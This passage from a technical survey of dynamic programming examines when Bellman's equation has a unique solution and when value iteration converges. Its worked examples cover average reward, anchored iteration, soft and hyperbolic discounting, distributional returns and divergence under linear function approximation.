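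When costs can be positive or negative, the optimal cost may not solve Bellman's equation. In a 2016 paper, Bertsekas describes an example from his work with Huizhen Yu in which the costs around a cycle add up to zero. This can happen with just three states. Suppose moving from state X to state Y costs 1, and moving back costs −1. The running total is then 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on starting from X, and −1, 0, −1, 0 and so on starting from Y. Neither total converges, so Bertsekas's definition of cost uses the upper limit, the highest value the total keeps returning to, which is 1 for X and 0 for Y. In a third state, S, a fair coin toss leads to X or Y at no cost. The two patterns cancel, so the expected running total from S is always 0, and the cost of S is 0. Bellman's equation would require it to be 0.5, the average of the costs of X and Y.

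### Boundary values: a casino and a logic

Fixing the values of the states where a process ends may or may not be enough. Wang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *The Gambler's Problem and Beyond*, analysed a textbook example in which a gambler with capital s, between 0 and 1, repeatedly stakes some of it. A lost bet costs the stake and a won bet adds the same amount. The probability p of losing is above one half. The game ends at 0, where the gambler gets nothing, or at 1, where the reward is 1. The boundary values are therefore f(0) = 0 and f(1) = 1, and in between

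f(s) = max over stakes a of [ p·f(s − a) + (1 − p)·f(s + a) ]

One solution is the probability of reaching the target with the best play. For p = 0.6 it is 0.4 at s = 1/2, 0.16 at s = 1/4 and 0.64 at s = 3/4, and filling in further midpoints produces a fractal curve. Every other solution takes a constant value C ≥ 1 at all points strictly between 0 and 1. Such a constant satisfies the equation because a small enough stake leads only to other points worth C, while staking everything earns at most 1. As in "quit or wait", the agent can keep waiting, here by making ever smaller bets.

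If capital and stakes are whole numbers, the gambler can't shrink the bets indefinitely, so a long enough losing streak ends the game under any policy, and the solution is unique. The solution is also unique when γ < 1. Wang and colleagues warn that Q-learning without discounting may reach a lower Bellman error at the wrong solution than near the right one, because a constant is much easier to approximate than a fractal.

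Xuan, Bozkurt and colleagues (2024), in *On the Uniqueness of Solution for the Bellman Equation of LTL Objectives*, found a similar gap in work on robot planning. Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a language for tasks such as "keep visiting the charging station and never enter the stairwell". To turn such a task into rewards, researchers mark some states as accepting, which means the agent satisfies the task if it keeps returning to them. Each visit to an accepting state earns 1 − γ_B and discounts the future by γ_B < 1. Other states earn nothing, and several published methods allow a discount factor of 1 there.

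In their three-state example, action α leads from the start to an accepting loop and action β to a loop that isn't accepting. The accepting loop satisfies V = (1 − γ_B) + γ_B·V, so its value is 1. The other loop satisfies V = V, which is true for any value. A learner that settles on V = 2 for that loop prefers β and never satisfies the task.

Xuan and colleagues prove that the solution is unique and correct if the value is fixed at zero in every set of states that the agent can't leave and that contains no accepting state. Imposing this condition requires knowing which states those are, but people in this field often use learning because they don't know the transitions. A table that starts at zero meets the condition without this knowledge, since updates within such a set only copy zeros. With a neural network, the values in these sets can move away from zero, because training on other states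 also changes them.

### Unbounded values and continuous states

A discount factor γ below 1 doesn't guarantee a unique solution either if value functions can grow without limit. Suppose an agent moves through states 0, 1, 2, … one at a time and never receives a reward. The equation is V(n) = γV(n + 1), and V(n) = c/γⁿ solves it for every c. If c isn't 0, the value grows in magnitude by a factor of 1/γ at each step, which exactly offsets the discounting. Only c = 0 gives a bounded function, the kind that the guarantee covers.

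Continuous control problems often have unbounded values, because costs grow with the distance from a target. In the 2017 paper, Bertsekas uses a system whose state x becomes ax + u at the next step, where u is the agent's control and the cost is u². (He writes γ for the system coefficient a, but it is not a discount factor.) With a = 2, the state doubles at each step unless the agent intervenes. A guess of the form J(x) = Px² keeps that form under value iteration, and P changes to

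a²P/(P + 1)

The fixed points are P = 0 and P = a² − 1 = 3. Since only control has a cost, doing nothing is optimal and the correct solution is P = 0. But value iteration from P = 1 gives 2, 2.67, 2.91 and approaches 3, as it does from any other positive start, however small. The solution P = 3 gives the lowest cost among linear policies that bring x back to zero. An engineer would probably prefer that policy, but it isn't optimal under the stated costs, which don't require x to return to zero.

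The second solution can remain even with a discount factor. With discount factor α, it is (αa² − 1)/α, or about 2.89 for a = 2 and α = 0.9. It stays positive unless α is at most 1/a² (0.25 here), where discounting at least offsets the growth of x².

*Is Bellman Equation Enough for Learning Control?* (You, Molu and Abraham, 2025) counts the solutions for linear systems with n state variables. It works mainly in continuous time, where Bellman's equation becomes a differential equation. For example, suppose a single variable x changes at the rate x + u, where u is the control, and cost accumulates at the rate x² + u². Trying a value function of the form V = Px² gives P² − 2P − 1 = 0, so P is 1 + √2 or 1 − √2. The control is then u = −Px, which makes x shrink to zero under the first solution and grow exponentially under the second.

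With n variables, P is a matrix built from the eigenvectors of a larger matrix. The larger matrix has 2n eigenvectors, whose eigenvalues form pairs λ and −λ. Choosing n of the eigenvectors gives a candidate for P, and their eigenvalues are the growth rates of the controlled system. Only the choice with all growth rates negative makes the system stable. You et al. conclude that there are at least as many solutions as ways of choosing n items from 2n, which is 6 for two variables and 184,756 for ten.

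That count is too high. If the eigenvalues are all different, choosing both members of a pair gives either no P or a non-symmetric P, which doesn't yield a value function that solves the equation. Taking one eigenvector from each pair leaves 2ⁿ choices, or 1,024 for ten variables. This matches the count for n unconnected one-variable systems, which have two solutions each and therefore 2ⁿ together. The number still grows exponentially, and only one solution is stable. Repeated eigenvalues can produce infinitely many solutions, as in the paper's two-variable example.

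A network can learn the wrong solution. You et al. trained a three-layer network on that two-variable example, using 10,000 sampled states, and brought the mean squared Bellman error below 10⁻⁴. But the network converged to the unstable solution, up to an added constant, and its policy drove the system away from the target. Other initial weights led to other solutions.

Fixing the value on a circle around the target didn't determine the answer, since adding 2√2 to the unstable solution makes it agree with the stable one there. Fixing inconsistent values on two circles left no solution. Using a network built so that its output is zero at the target and positive everywhere else did work. In a stabilisation task with positive costs, the true value function has this form and the unstable solutions don't. On a simulated drone, the resulting controller had a trajectory cost of 8.64, compared with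 362.31 for an earlier method. The restriction suits tasks whose goal is a resting point. The paper leaves open tasks that need a repeating motion, such as making a robot walk. In Bertsekas's example, the restriction would exclude the optimal solution, because it is zero everywhere, and select P = 3.

### Average reward

For a process that never ends, an agent can maximise the average reward per step instead of the total. The optimal average is called the gain, g. If it is the same from every state, the equation is

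h(s) + g = max_a [ r(s,a) + Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) h(s′) ]

The function h measures how much better or worse it is to start in one state than in another. Adding the same constant to h in every state leaves the equation true, so only differences in h between states are meaningful.

In the two-state problem from earlier, "stay" in A gives a reward of 1, "go" gives 0, and B gives 2 on every step, so g = 2. The equation for B then holds for any h(B), and the equation for A gives h(A) = h(B) − 2. An agent that starts in A therefore ends up 2 behind one that starts in B, because it spends one step without reward. The long-run average does not reflect this loss, since even an agent that stays in A for a million steps before moving has an average of 2.

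Undiscounted value iteration on this problem gives (1, 2), (2, 4), (4, 6), (6, 8). From (2, 4) on, both values grow by 2 per round and their difference stays at −2. Bellman found this kind of steady growth in 1957. Lee and Ryu (2025) show in *Optimal Non-Asymptotic Rates of Value Iteration for Average-Reward MDPs* that dividing the values after k rounds by k recovers the gain with an error of order 1/k.

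Relative value iteration keeps the numbers bounded by subtracting a reference value after each round, such as the new value of state B. The example then goes from (0, 0) to (−1, 0) to (−2, 0) and stays there, and the number subtracted each time is the gain, 2. A classical theorem guarantees convergence if every policy leads into a single recurring set of states and no optimal policy moves through its states in a fixed cycle. The alternating pair of states violates the second condition, and relative value iteration started from (1, 0) alternates between (1, 0) and (−1, 0) forever. Averaging each new guess with the previous one stops this alternation, since the average of (1, 0) and (0, 1) is (0.5, 0.5), which is a solution.

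Some problems have regions that the agent can't leave after entering. The gain then depends on the starting state, so a second equation is needed, in which g(s) equals the largest expected gain at the next state over all actions. The agent has to try to reach the best region and also act well once there.

### Anchored value iteration

Averaging with the previous guess is safe but slow. Lee and Ryu's 2023 method instead averages with the very first guess, an idea that goes back to the mathematician Benjamin Halpern's work in 1967:

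Uₖ = βₖU₀ + (1 − βₖ)TUₖ₋₁

At γ = 1 the weight βₖ is 1/(k + 1), so the starting guess, the anchor, has less influence each round. If a fixed point exists and the first application of T lowers no value, the Bellman error after k rounds is at most 1/(k + 1) times the distance from U₀ to any fixed point above it. The values also converge to a fixed point, though the theorem gives no rate. A small Bellman error doesn't by itself imply that the values converge, so the proof has to show separately that they never decrease and stay bounded.

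In the alternating problem, anchoring from (1, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5), (0.67, 0.33), (0.5, 0.5), (0.6, 0.4), with swings that die away. Anchoring doesn't guarantee the correct solution when there are several. In "quit or wait", an estimate that starts at 5 stays there. Starting at 0 gives 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on towards the correct value of 1, which plain value iteration reaches in one round.

Lee and Ryu prove that no method can improve on the rate of 1/(k + 1) in the worst case if it builds its guesses from the starting point and the changes T has produced so far. Their proof uses a chain of states with a reward near one end. Each application of T carries the effect of that reward only one state further along the chain, so after k rounds some state is still unaffected.

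Anchoring also helps when γ is just below 1. For a fixed policy with γ = 0.999, the Bellman error after 100 rounds is guaranteed to be at most about 0.02 times the initial value error, compared with 1.8 times for plain value iteration. However, the value error shrinks no faster than with plain value iteration. At this γ, the value error can be up to 1,000 times the Bellman error, so an agent that needs accurate values gains little from the smaller Bellman error.

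Later work extended the method to average rewards, where T usually has no fixed point because the values keep growing. Lee and Ryu's 2025 paper proves a rate of 8/(k + 1), within a factor of 8 of the best possible, when no action can lower the attainable gain. Their bound for general problems was weaker, and they conjectured that such problems are harder. Zurek and Chen disproved this for the Bellman error in *Faster Fixed-Point Methods for Multichain MDPs* (2025). Their algorithm first runs n rounds of plain value iteration and estimates the gain from the average growth per round. It then runs n anchored rounds from the values reached, subtracting the estimated gain each time. The Bellman error falls in proportion to 1/n from the start, whatever the structure of the problem. The guaranteed quality of the policy can still depend on how long an agent may spend on actions that lower its attainable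 gain.

For discounted problems, Zurek and Chen also propose using anchoring for about 1/(1 − γ) rounds and then switching to plain value iteration, which achieves the best possible Bellman error up to a constant factor. *Minimax-optimal Halpern iterations for Lipschitz maps* (2026) finds that the optimal anchored iteration has a similar two-stage pattern under norms such as the maximum norm, but not under the Euclidean norm.

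### Knowing when to stop

The stopping factor γ/(1 − γ) is infinite at γ = 1, and *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for MDPs via Anchoring* (2025) notes that the usual estimates then give no useful information. This can cause trouble even when the equation has only one solution. Suppose a machine succeeds with probability 0.0005 at each step, fails permanently with the same probability, and otherwise continues. Its chance of eventual success is 0.5, but value iteration from zero gives 0.0005 after one round, and a programmer who stops once the change is below 0.001 would stop there.

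Engineers verify safety with probabilistic model checkers, programs that compute, for example, the probability that a system ever reaches a dangerous state. *Sound Value Iteration* (2018) reports that two leading checkers, PRISM and Storm, used value iteration by default, and that the stopping problem affected practical benchmarks as well as invented examples.

Interval iteration replaces the single guess with two, one known to be too low and one known to be too high. For probabilities, these can start at 0 and 1. T preserves the order of guesses, so the true value stays between the two sequences, and the error is never larger than the gap between them. For the machine above, the gap after k rounds is 0.999ᵏ, which falls below 0.001 after 6,905 rounds. The midpoint is then within 0.0005 of the true value.

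The two sequences may not meet if the agent can wait. Suppose quitting succeeds with probability ½ and waiting changes nothing, so V = max(½, V). The lower sequence reaches ½, but the upper one stays at 1. *Sound Value Iteration for Simple Stochastic Games* (2024) explains that the upper sequence converges to the largest fixed point, which can be too high only if the problem contains end components, sets of states in which the agent can remain forever. Merging each maximal end component into one state and keeping only the actions that lead out of it fixes this. In the example, this removes "wait" and leaves V = ½ as the only solution, so the two sequences meet. Like the condition for temporal-logic tasks, this fix requires knowing which transitions are possible.

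Expected rewards add a difficulty because they have no obvious upper limit to start from. *Sound Value Iteration* avoids guessing one. It runs ordinary value iteration for k rounds and also computes the probability that the process is still undecided after k steps. It uses both results to derive lower and upper bounds on what the undecided part can still contribute. In the machine example, one round gives a 0.0005 probability of success and a 0.999 probability that the machine is still running. Since the machine is then in the same state as before, its value must satisfy V = 0.0005 + 0.999V, and the bounds meet at 0.5 immediately. With many undecided states, the bounds converge more gradually.

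## Which other objectives keep the guarantee, and which lose it?

The contraction proof requires a constant discount factor below 1 and a way of combining values that never enlarges the difference between two guesses. Many other objectives fail one of these requirements. Some still have a single solution, but others don't, even in problems with one or two states.

### Discounting that varies with state or time

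Economists often let the discount factor change with circumstances, and in some models it exceeds 1 for a while. Stachurski and Zhang (2019), in *Dynamic Programming with State-Dependent Discounting*, study factors γ(z) that depend on a randomly changing state z, which the agent can't influence. The weight of a future reward is the product of all the factors before it. Their condition for convergence, called eventual discounting, is that for some number of steps n, the expected product of the first n factors is below 1 from every starting state.

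With finitely many states, eventual discounting can be tested using a matrix whose entry for z and z′ is γ(z) times the probability of moving from z to z′. Eventual discounting holds exactly when the matrix's spectral radius, the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues, is below 1. The spectral radius is the matrix's long-run growth factor under repeated multiplication.

One of their examples comes from a model of government spending. The factor starts at 1.02, stays there with a probability of up to 0.82 per step, and otherwise drops permanently to a value below 1. The eigenvalues are the lower factor and 0.82 × 1.02 ≈ 0.84, so the condition holds. Suppose the lower factor is 0.9 and every step pays 1. The low state is then worth 10, and the high state satisfies

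V(high) = 1 + 1.02 [ 0.82·V(high) + 0.18·10 ]

which gives about 17.3. T is not a contraction here in the ordinary maximum norm. If two guesses differ by 1 in both states, their largest difference is 1.02 after one round, 1.018 after two, 1.0005 after three and 0.971 after four. Four rounds together do form a contraction, and that is enough. By Banach's theorem the four-round map has exactly one fixed point V. Applying T to V gives another fixed point of the four-round map, so TV must equal V. A weighted norm leads to the same conclusion. If differences in the high state count only half, T shrinks the distance by at least 7% in every round.

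If the high factor stays high with probability 0.99 instead, the spectral radius is 1.0098 and the expected total is infinite. The equation still has a solution, but it gives V(high) ≈ −112 even though every reward is positive. Value iteration from zero grows without limit and never approaches this solution.

An average discount factor below 1 is enough to guarantee convergence when the factors at different steps are independent, but not when high factors tend to follow one another. Stachurski and Zhang calculate the spectral radius, which must be below 1, for a factor that is typically about 0.95 and whose logarithm drifts randomly. It is 0.970 when the correlation between successive steps is 0.90, but 1.006 when the correlation is 0.94 and the shocks are the same size.

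*Perov's Contraction Principle and Dynamic Programming with Stochastic Discounting* (2021) also proves that a unique solution exists when there are finitely many discount states, using a theorem that replaces the single contraction factor with a matrix of factors. *Dynamic Programming* (2024) also lets the discount factor depend on the action and the next state. The agent's choices then affect how heavily it discounts, so each policy has its own matrix.

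The discount factor can also depend on time. In *Non-stationary and Varying-discounting Markov Decision Processes for Reinforcement Learning*, Chen and Allen (2025) let the rewards and transitions change from step to step as well. The value of a state then depends on the time t, and the equation relates V_t to V_{t+1}. If the factors alternate between 1.2 and 0.6 and every step pays 1, the same state is worth 7.86 before a factor of 1.2 and 5.71 before a factor of 0.6. A solution is a sequence of value functions rather than one function that T leaves unchanged.

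Chen and Allen prove that value iteration and a version of Q-learning converge if rewards are bounded, the products of successive discount factors tend to zero, and a single bound holds for the sum of discount weights from any starting time. Keeping every factor below 1 wouldn't be enough. For example, the factors 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on have products 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, which tend to zero but have an infinite sum, so a reward of 1 per step would have infinite value.

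### Non-linear discounting and other ways of combining rewards

People may discount losses at a different rate from gains, or large amounts at a different rate from small ones. Bäuerle, Jaśkiewicz and Nowak (2020), in *Stochastic dynamic programming with non-linear discounting*, replace γV(s′) with δ(V(s′)), where δ is an increasing function. Their main condition is

|δ(x) − δ(y)| ≤ g(|x − y|), with g(z) < z for every z > 0

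This brings any two values closer together, but the ratio g(z)/z may come arbitrarily close to 1, and then Banach's theorem doesn't apply. Bäuerle and colleagues instead use an extension of the theorem by Janusz Matkowski.

An example is δ(x) = x/(1 + x) for non-negative values. A loop without rewards has the equation V = V/(1 + V), whose only solution is 0. Iterating from 1 gives 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, which converges to 0, but the error falls like 1/n instead of geometrically. If the reward is 1 per step, iterating from 0 gives 1, 1.5, 1.6, 1.615 and quickly approaches the golden ratio, about 1.618.

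The solution to Bellman's equation is unique if a weight function bounds the rewards from above and below and some further conditions hold. If rewards can be arbitrarily negative, the best achievable value still solves the equation but may not be the only solution. The results depend on discounting after taking the expectation at each step. Jaśkiewicz and Nowak, in earlier work with Matkowski, took a single expectation at the end, and the optimal policy then depended on the agent's whole history.

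Other objectives replace the sum. A chemist searching for a drug may care only about the best compound found, and a network engineer about the slowest link on a route. *Recursive Reward Aggregation* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) covers any summary that a program can compute one reward at a time. The rule for the discounted maximum is m = max(r, γm′), where m′ summarizes the later rewards. The paper's condition for a unique solution is that, for every possible reward, the rule multiplies the difference between any two later summaries by at most a fixed factor below 1. The discounted maximum meets this condition with factor γ. Under this rule, with γ = 0.9, B is worth 2 and A is worth 1.8 in the two-state problem. Without discounting, the equation for B has many solutions, as does the one in "quit or wait".

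A unique solution doesn't help if the equation describes the wrong objective. Suppose an agent receives 1 now and then either 0 or 2 with equal probability. Ignoring discounting, the expected maximum is 1.5, the average of 1 and 2. An equation that takes the maximum of the expected rewards gives max(1, 1) = 1. Tang and colleagues point out that an early method for maximum rewards exchanged the expectation and the maximum in this way. Ordinary discounted sums avoid the problem, since the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations.

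An agent that dislikes risk may minimise the expected exponential of its total cost, which penalises bad outcomes heavily. The exponentials of the step costs then multiply along the path. Suppose each step costs 0.1 and the process ends after each step with probability 0.2. The expected exponential J satisfies J = e^0.1 (0.2 + 0.8J), so J ≈ 1.91. If each step costs 0.3 instead, the multiplier on J is 0.8·e^0.3, or about 1.08. This is above 1, so the expected exponential is infinite, even though the expected total cost is only 1.5.

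*Affine Monotonic and Risk-Sensitive Models in Dynamic Programming* (Bertsekas, 2016) applies the eigenvalue test to each policy's matrix of multipliers. Policies that pass correspond to proper policies, so Bellman's equation has a unique solution if at least one policy passes and every policy that fails has infinite cost from some state. Otherwise, the optimal cost may not solve the equation, and the largest solution is the best cost among the policies that pass.

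### Distributions of returns

An agent can also learn the whole distribution of the return (the random discounted total of rewards) and summarise it afterwards. *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* (Bellemare, Dabney and Munos, 2017) uses a version of Bellman's equation in which the return from a state has the same distribution as the reward plus γ times the return from the next state.

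For a fixed policy, the distributional Bellman operator, which updates a guess at the full distribution of returns, is a contraction in the Wasserstein distance. This distance pairs outcomes from two distributions so that the average gap within pairs is as small as possible. When two guesses are updated, their outcomes can be paired to share the same random reward and next state. The reward then cancels within each pair, and discounting multiplies the gap by γ. With repeated updates, the distribution therefore converges to a single solution, and its mean and variance also converge.

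Total variation, which compares the probabilities that two distributions give to the same events, doesn't work because discounting doesn't always shrink it. A return that is always 0 and a return that is always 1 are as far apart as possible in total variation. With a discount factor of 0.9, they become 0 and 0.9, and the distance is the same.

The optimality operator isn't a contraction in any distance between distributions. In one of the paper's examples, a first state leads without reward to a second, where the agent chooses between a certain reward of 0 and a gamble that gives ε + 1 or ε − 1 with equal probability. For small positive ε, the gamble is slightly better. Suppose the guess is correct except that it gives the gamble's return as −ε ± 1. With ε = 0.01, its distance from the solution is 0.02. The greedy action under this guess is the certain 0, so one application of the operator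 gives the first state a return of 0 instead of 0.01 ± 1. Without discounting, the distance rises to 1. The error in the mean falls from 0.02 to 0.01 in the same step, and Bellemare and colleagues prove that the means always converge as usual.

If ε is 0, the two actions tie and there may be no fixed point. For example, if a rule chooses the gamble when the current guess for the first state is a certain 0, and chooses the certain 0 otherwise, the distribution alternates forever while its mean stays at 0. A consistent order of preference among optimal policies restores a unique fixed point. If only one policy is optimal in a finite problem, the greedy policy eventually settles on it, and the distribution then converges because the update for a fixed policy is a contraction.

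Despite the instability, the distributional agent performed well in practice. Its median score across 57 Atari video games was 178% of the human baseline, compared with 79% for DQN, a neural-network version of Q-learning that estimates only means.

### Soft choice rules

A greedy agent can switch actions after a tiny change in its estimates. A Boltzmann policy changes gradually instead, by choosing each action with probability proportional to e^βQ(s,a). A higher β makes it greedier. The natural value of a state is then the average of the Q-values under these probabilities:

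Σ_a Q(s,a) e^βQ(s,a) / Σ_a e^βQ(s,a)

The weights in this average depend on the values, so it can enlarge differences, which an average with fixed weights can't do. Raising the better action's value also gives that action more weight. With β = 1, raising the better of two values from 2 to 3 while the other stays at 0 raises the average from 1.76 to 2.86, an increase of 1.10. If γ is close enough to 1, discounting doesn't offset this expansion.

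Even a problem with one state can have several solutions. Let γ = 0.98 and β = 1. The agent can quit, which gives a reward of 0 and ends the process, or continue, which gives a reward of 0.2 and returns it to the same state. The Boltzmann equation then has three solutions, approximately 0.33, 2.85 and 9.98. At 0.33, the agent expects little future reward, so it continues with a probability of only 63%, and frequent quitting keeps its return low. At 9.98, it almost always continues, and its return is close to the optimal 10. Value iteration converges to the low solution from any starting guess between 0 and 2.85, and to the high one from any guess above 2.85.

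Asadi and Littman (2016), in *An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning*, published the first example of this kind that they knew of. It has two states, two actions and γ = 0.98, and it has two fixed points at each β in a range that includes 16.55. They ran SARSA, a form of temporal-difference learning that estimates the Q-function of the policy the agent is following, with a constant step size of 0.1. The estimates moved back and forth between the two fixed points and never settled. They also tested value iteration with the Boltzmann average on 200 random problems. It did not stop within 1,000 iterations on 8 of them, and it had more than one fixed point on 3.

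Policy-gradient methods adjust the action probabilities directly. According to *Implicit Policy for Reinforcement Learning* (2018), each fixed point also corresponds to a policy where a policy-gradient method with a bonus for randomness stops making changes. Such a method can therefore also settle at any of several solutions.

Replacing the average with the log-sum-exp function restores the contraction:

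(1/β) log Σ_a e^βQ(s,a)

When one Q-value rises slightly, this function rises by that action's Boltzmann probability times the increase. The probabilities are never negative and add up to 1, so the result can't change by more than the largest change in any Q-value. Mellowmax, the operator that Asadi and Littman propose, divides the sum by the number of actions before taking the logarithm. This only subtracts a constant, so the same limit applies to mellowmax. In their random problems, iteration with mellowmax always stopped, and there was always one fixed point.

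A unique solution can still be poor. In the quit-or-continue problem, mellowmax with β = 1 has a single solution, 0.24, which is lower than all three Boltzmann solutions. Its solution rises to 7.9 at β = 16.55 and approaches 10 as β grows. Log-sum-exp gives 10.002 at β = 1, which includes a bonus of 1/β times the policy's entropy, a measure of how random the policy is.

Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, interprets this bonus as the value of being able to choose, and shows that the log-sum-exp equation has a unique solution for every positive β if all discount factors are below 1. If some actions have a discount factor above 1, the equation can have no finite solution when β is below a threshold. For example, suppose quitting gives a reward of 0 and ends the process, while repeating gives a reward of −1 and multiplies the future value by 1.5. Quitting at once is best,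 and its value of 0 solves the ordinary equation. The log-sum-exp equation has no finite solution for β below about 0.95, because the bonus is then large and every repetition multiplies it.

Another remedy is to keep the Boltzmann average but raise β during the iteration. With n actions, the average is at most log(n)/β below the maximum, so the difference vanishes as β grows. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Boltzmann Softmax Updates*, prove that the values then converge to the optimum, even if some early rounds expand distances. With a fixed β, the remaining error is at most log(n)/(β(1 − γ)). A soft rule can also reduce the overestimation that comes from taking a maximum over noisy estimates. *Revisiting the Softmax Bellman Operator* (2018) reports that mellowmax reduces this overestimation more than the Boltzmann average, which approaches the maximum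 faster as β rises.

### Hyperbolic discounting

In experiments, people often discount heavily between now and the next step but much less between later steps. Economists approximate this hyperbolic pattern with the weights 1, bγ, bγ², bγ³ and so on, where b is below 1. Let b = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, and suppose the agent can have a reward of 10 at step 10 or 12 at step 11. In advance it prefers to wait, because the extra step multiplies the later reward by only 0.9, and 0.9 × 12 = 10.8, which is more than 10. At step 10 it takes the 10, because the later reward is now worth only 0.45 × 12 = 5.4.

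Bellman's principle of optimality fails here, because the rest of today's best plan is no longer best for the agent who has to carry it out. The usual solution treats the agent at each step as a separate player, or self, who predicts what later selves will do. Let V be the value of their behaviour with ordinary discounting. The current self then chooses the action that maximises

r(s,a) + bγ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) V(s′)

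but V itself is computed with γ, not bγ. A consistent solution is an equilibrium, in which each self's choice is best given the choices of the later ones. The contraction proof doesn't apply, because a small change in V can make the current self switch to an action that is much worse by the standard of V.

Suppose an orchard yields 1 per step while it stands, or 3 once if the agent cuts it down. If later selves will preserve it, V is 10, and leaving it standing is worth 1 + 0.45 × 10 = 5.5 to the current self. This is more than 3, so the current self preserves it too. If later selves will cut it down, V is 3, and leaving it standing is worth only 1 + 0.45 × 3 = 2.35, so the current self cuts it down. Both patterns are equilibria. With b = 1, only preserving the orchard would be an equilibrium, because waiting one step before cutting would be worth 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7, which is more than cutting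 immediately.

Calculating backward from a fixed last step gives one answer. The last self cuts the orchard down, so the one before it does too, and so on back to the first, however long the horizon. *Consumption-Savings Decisions with Quasi-Geometric Discounting* (Krusell and Smith, 2000) likewise finds a well-defined answer for saving decisions over a finite horizon. With an infinite horizon, it can't rule out that two identical people in the same situation decide differently.

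The orchard example would still have both equilibria if its numbers were slightly different. *Multiple solutions under quasi-exponential discounting* shows that this is typical. Whole ranges of problems have several equilibria with different payoffs, even with few states and actions, and some have an "addictive" equilibrium alongside a "virtuous" one.

Multiple solutions also cause problems for numerical methods. In *Ruling Out Multiplicity of Smooth Equilibria in Dynamic Games*, Maliar and Maliar discuss a simple growth problem where such methods fail to converge even though a smooth solution is known. They attribute the failure to a continuum of other smooth solutions, and propose ruling these out with boundary conditions or restrictions on the shape of the policy.

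### The objectives compared

Unless otherwise noted, the table covers problems with finitely many states and actions, and with bounded rewards. "Solution" means a finite solution of the relevant version of Bellman's equation.

| Objective | Does a solution exist? | Is it unique? | Does repeated application converge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected discounted sum, γ < 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes, by a factor of γ per round |
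| State-dependent discounting, spectral radius < 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes, but early rounds may expand distances |
| Time-varying discounting under Chen and Allen's conditions | Yes, one function per time step | Yes, among bounded sequences | Yes |
| Non-linear discounting under Bäuerle and colleagues' conditions | Yes | Yes; not always if rewards are unbounded below | Yes for bounded rewards, possibly slower than geometrically |
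| Discounted maximum, no randomness | Yes | Yes | Yes, by a factor of γ per round |
| Expected exponential cost | Yes, if policies that fail the eigenvalue test can't be optimal | Yes, under the same condition | Yes, under the same condition |
| Return distribution, fixed policy | Yes | Yes | Yes, in Wasserstein distance |
| Return distribution, best policy | Not always | Not always | The means do; the distributions may not |
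| Boltzmann average, fixed β | Yes | Not always | Not always |
| Log-sum-exp or mellowmax, γ < 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes, by a factor of γ per round |
| Hyperbolic discounting | Yes, if the selves may randomise | Often not | Not always; the result can depend on the starting guess |

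## Does convergence survive when the values of a fixed policy are approximated?

Convergence survives if the approximation is linear and the fit weights each state by how often the policy visits it. With other weights, the estimates can grow without limit, even when the approximation can represent the correct values exactly. The earlier results apply to an agent that stores a separate number for each state. An agent with too many states for a table needs function approximation, which uses a formula with fewer adjustable parameters than there are states. Evaluating one fixed policy π is the easiest case because the policy's Bellman operator T_π has no maximum.

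### A Bellman step followed by a projection

In linear function approximation, the designer describes each state s by a few numbers, its features φ₁(s), …, φ_k(s). The estimate is a weighted sum of them:

V_θ(s) = θ₁φ₁(s) + … + θ_kφ_k(s)

The agent can change only the parameters θ, which all states share, so raising the estimate for one state also changes the estimates for others. Applying T_π to V_θ usually gives a function that no choice of θ can reproduce. The agent has to replace it with the closest function that the formula can produce. This replacement is a projection, written Π. For a function U, it chooses the θ that minimises

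Σ_s d(s) [ V_θ(s) − U(s) ]²

where the weights d(s) add up to 1. In a regression on data, d(s) is the share of the data that comes from state s.

A full round is V ← ΠT_πV, and its fixed points solve the projected Bellman equation, V = ΠT_πV. Temporal-difference learning looks for the same solution in small steps. After moving from s to s′ with reward r, the agent changes every parameter:

θᵢ ← θᵢ + α [ r + γV_θ(s′) − V_θ(s) ] φᵢ(s)

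An example that goes back to John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy shows how convergence can fail when values are approximated. State 1 leads to state 2, state 2 leads back to itself, and all rewards are zero. The estimates depend on a single parameter θ, and are θ for state 1 and 2θ for state 2. The correct values are both zero, which θ = 0 represents exactly.

Both states lead to state 2, so the Bellman step gives both the target 2γθ. A least-squares fit with equal weights then sets θ′ to minimise (θ′ − 2γθ)² + (2θ′ − 2γθ)². Setting the derivative to zero gives 5θ′ = 6γθ, so each round multiplies θ by 6γ/5. At γ = 0.9, the estimates grow by 8% per round and are about 2,200 times their initial size after 100 rounds.

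| Starting from θ = 1 | Values | Largest value | Euclidean length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial guess | (1, 2) | 2 | 2.24 |
| After the Bellman step | (1.8, 1.8) | 1.8 | 2.55 |
| After the projection | (1.08, 2.16) | 2.16 | 2.41 |

The Bellman step shrinks the largest value, as the contraction proof guarantees, but lengthens the vector. The projection does the opposite, and neither norm shrinks over the whole round.

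With equal weights, the average temporal-difference update changes θ by +0.2αθ, so θ moves away from zero however small the step size α is. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) works through a case with less even weights, where γ = 0.99 and 99% of the data comes from state 1, and the average change is about +0.97αθ. More data doesn't help either, which Rawat contrasts with overfitting, a problem that larger samples can fix.

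What does help is a different weighting. If a share p of the weight is on state 1, each round multiplies θ by

γ (4 − 2p)/(4 − 3p)

At γ = 0.9, this factor is below 1 as long as p is less than one third. An agent that follows the process itself spends one step in state 1 and every later step in state 2, so its long-run share p is 0 and the factor is γ.

### Weighting states as the policy visits them

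Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997), in *An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, proved that this works in general. Let d(s) be the long-run share of steps that the policy spends in state s, and measure the size of a function U by

‖U‖_d = √( Σ_s d(s) U(s)² )

If two guesses differ by D, the rewards cancel in the Bellman step, and the new difference in each state is γ times the average of D over the possible next states. The square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares, so the squared size of the new difference is at most γ² times the average of D² at the next state. If the agent's current state has distribution d, its next state does too, because long-run shares don't change from one step to the next. The average of D² at the next state is therefore ‖D‖_d², so T_π multiplies distances in this norm by at most γ.

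The projection uses the same norm, and in that norm it drops a perpendicular onto the set of representable functions. Pythagoras's theorem gives

‖U‖_d² = ‖ΠU‖_d² + ‖U − ΠU‖_d²

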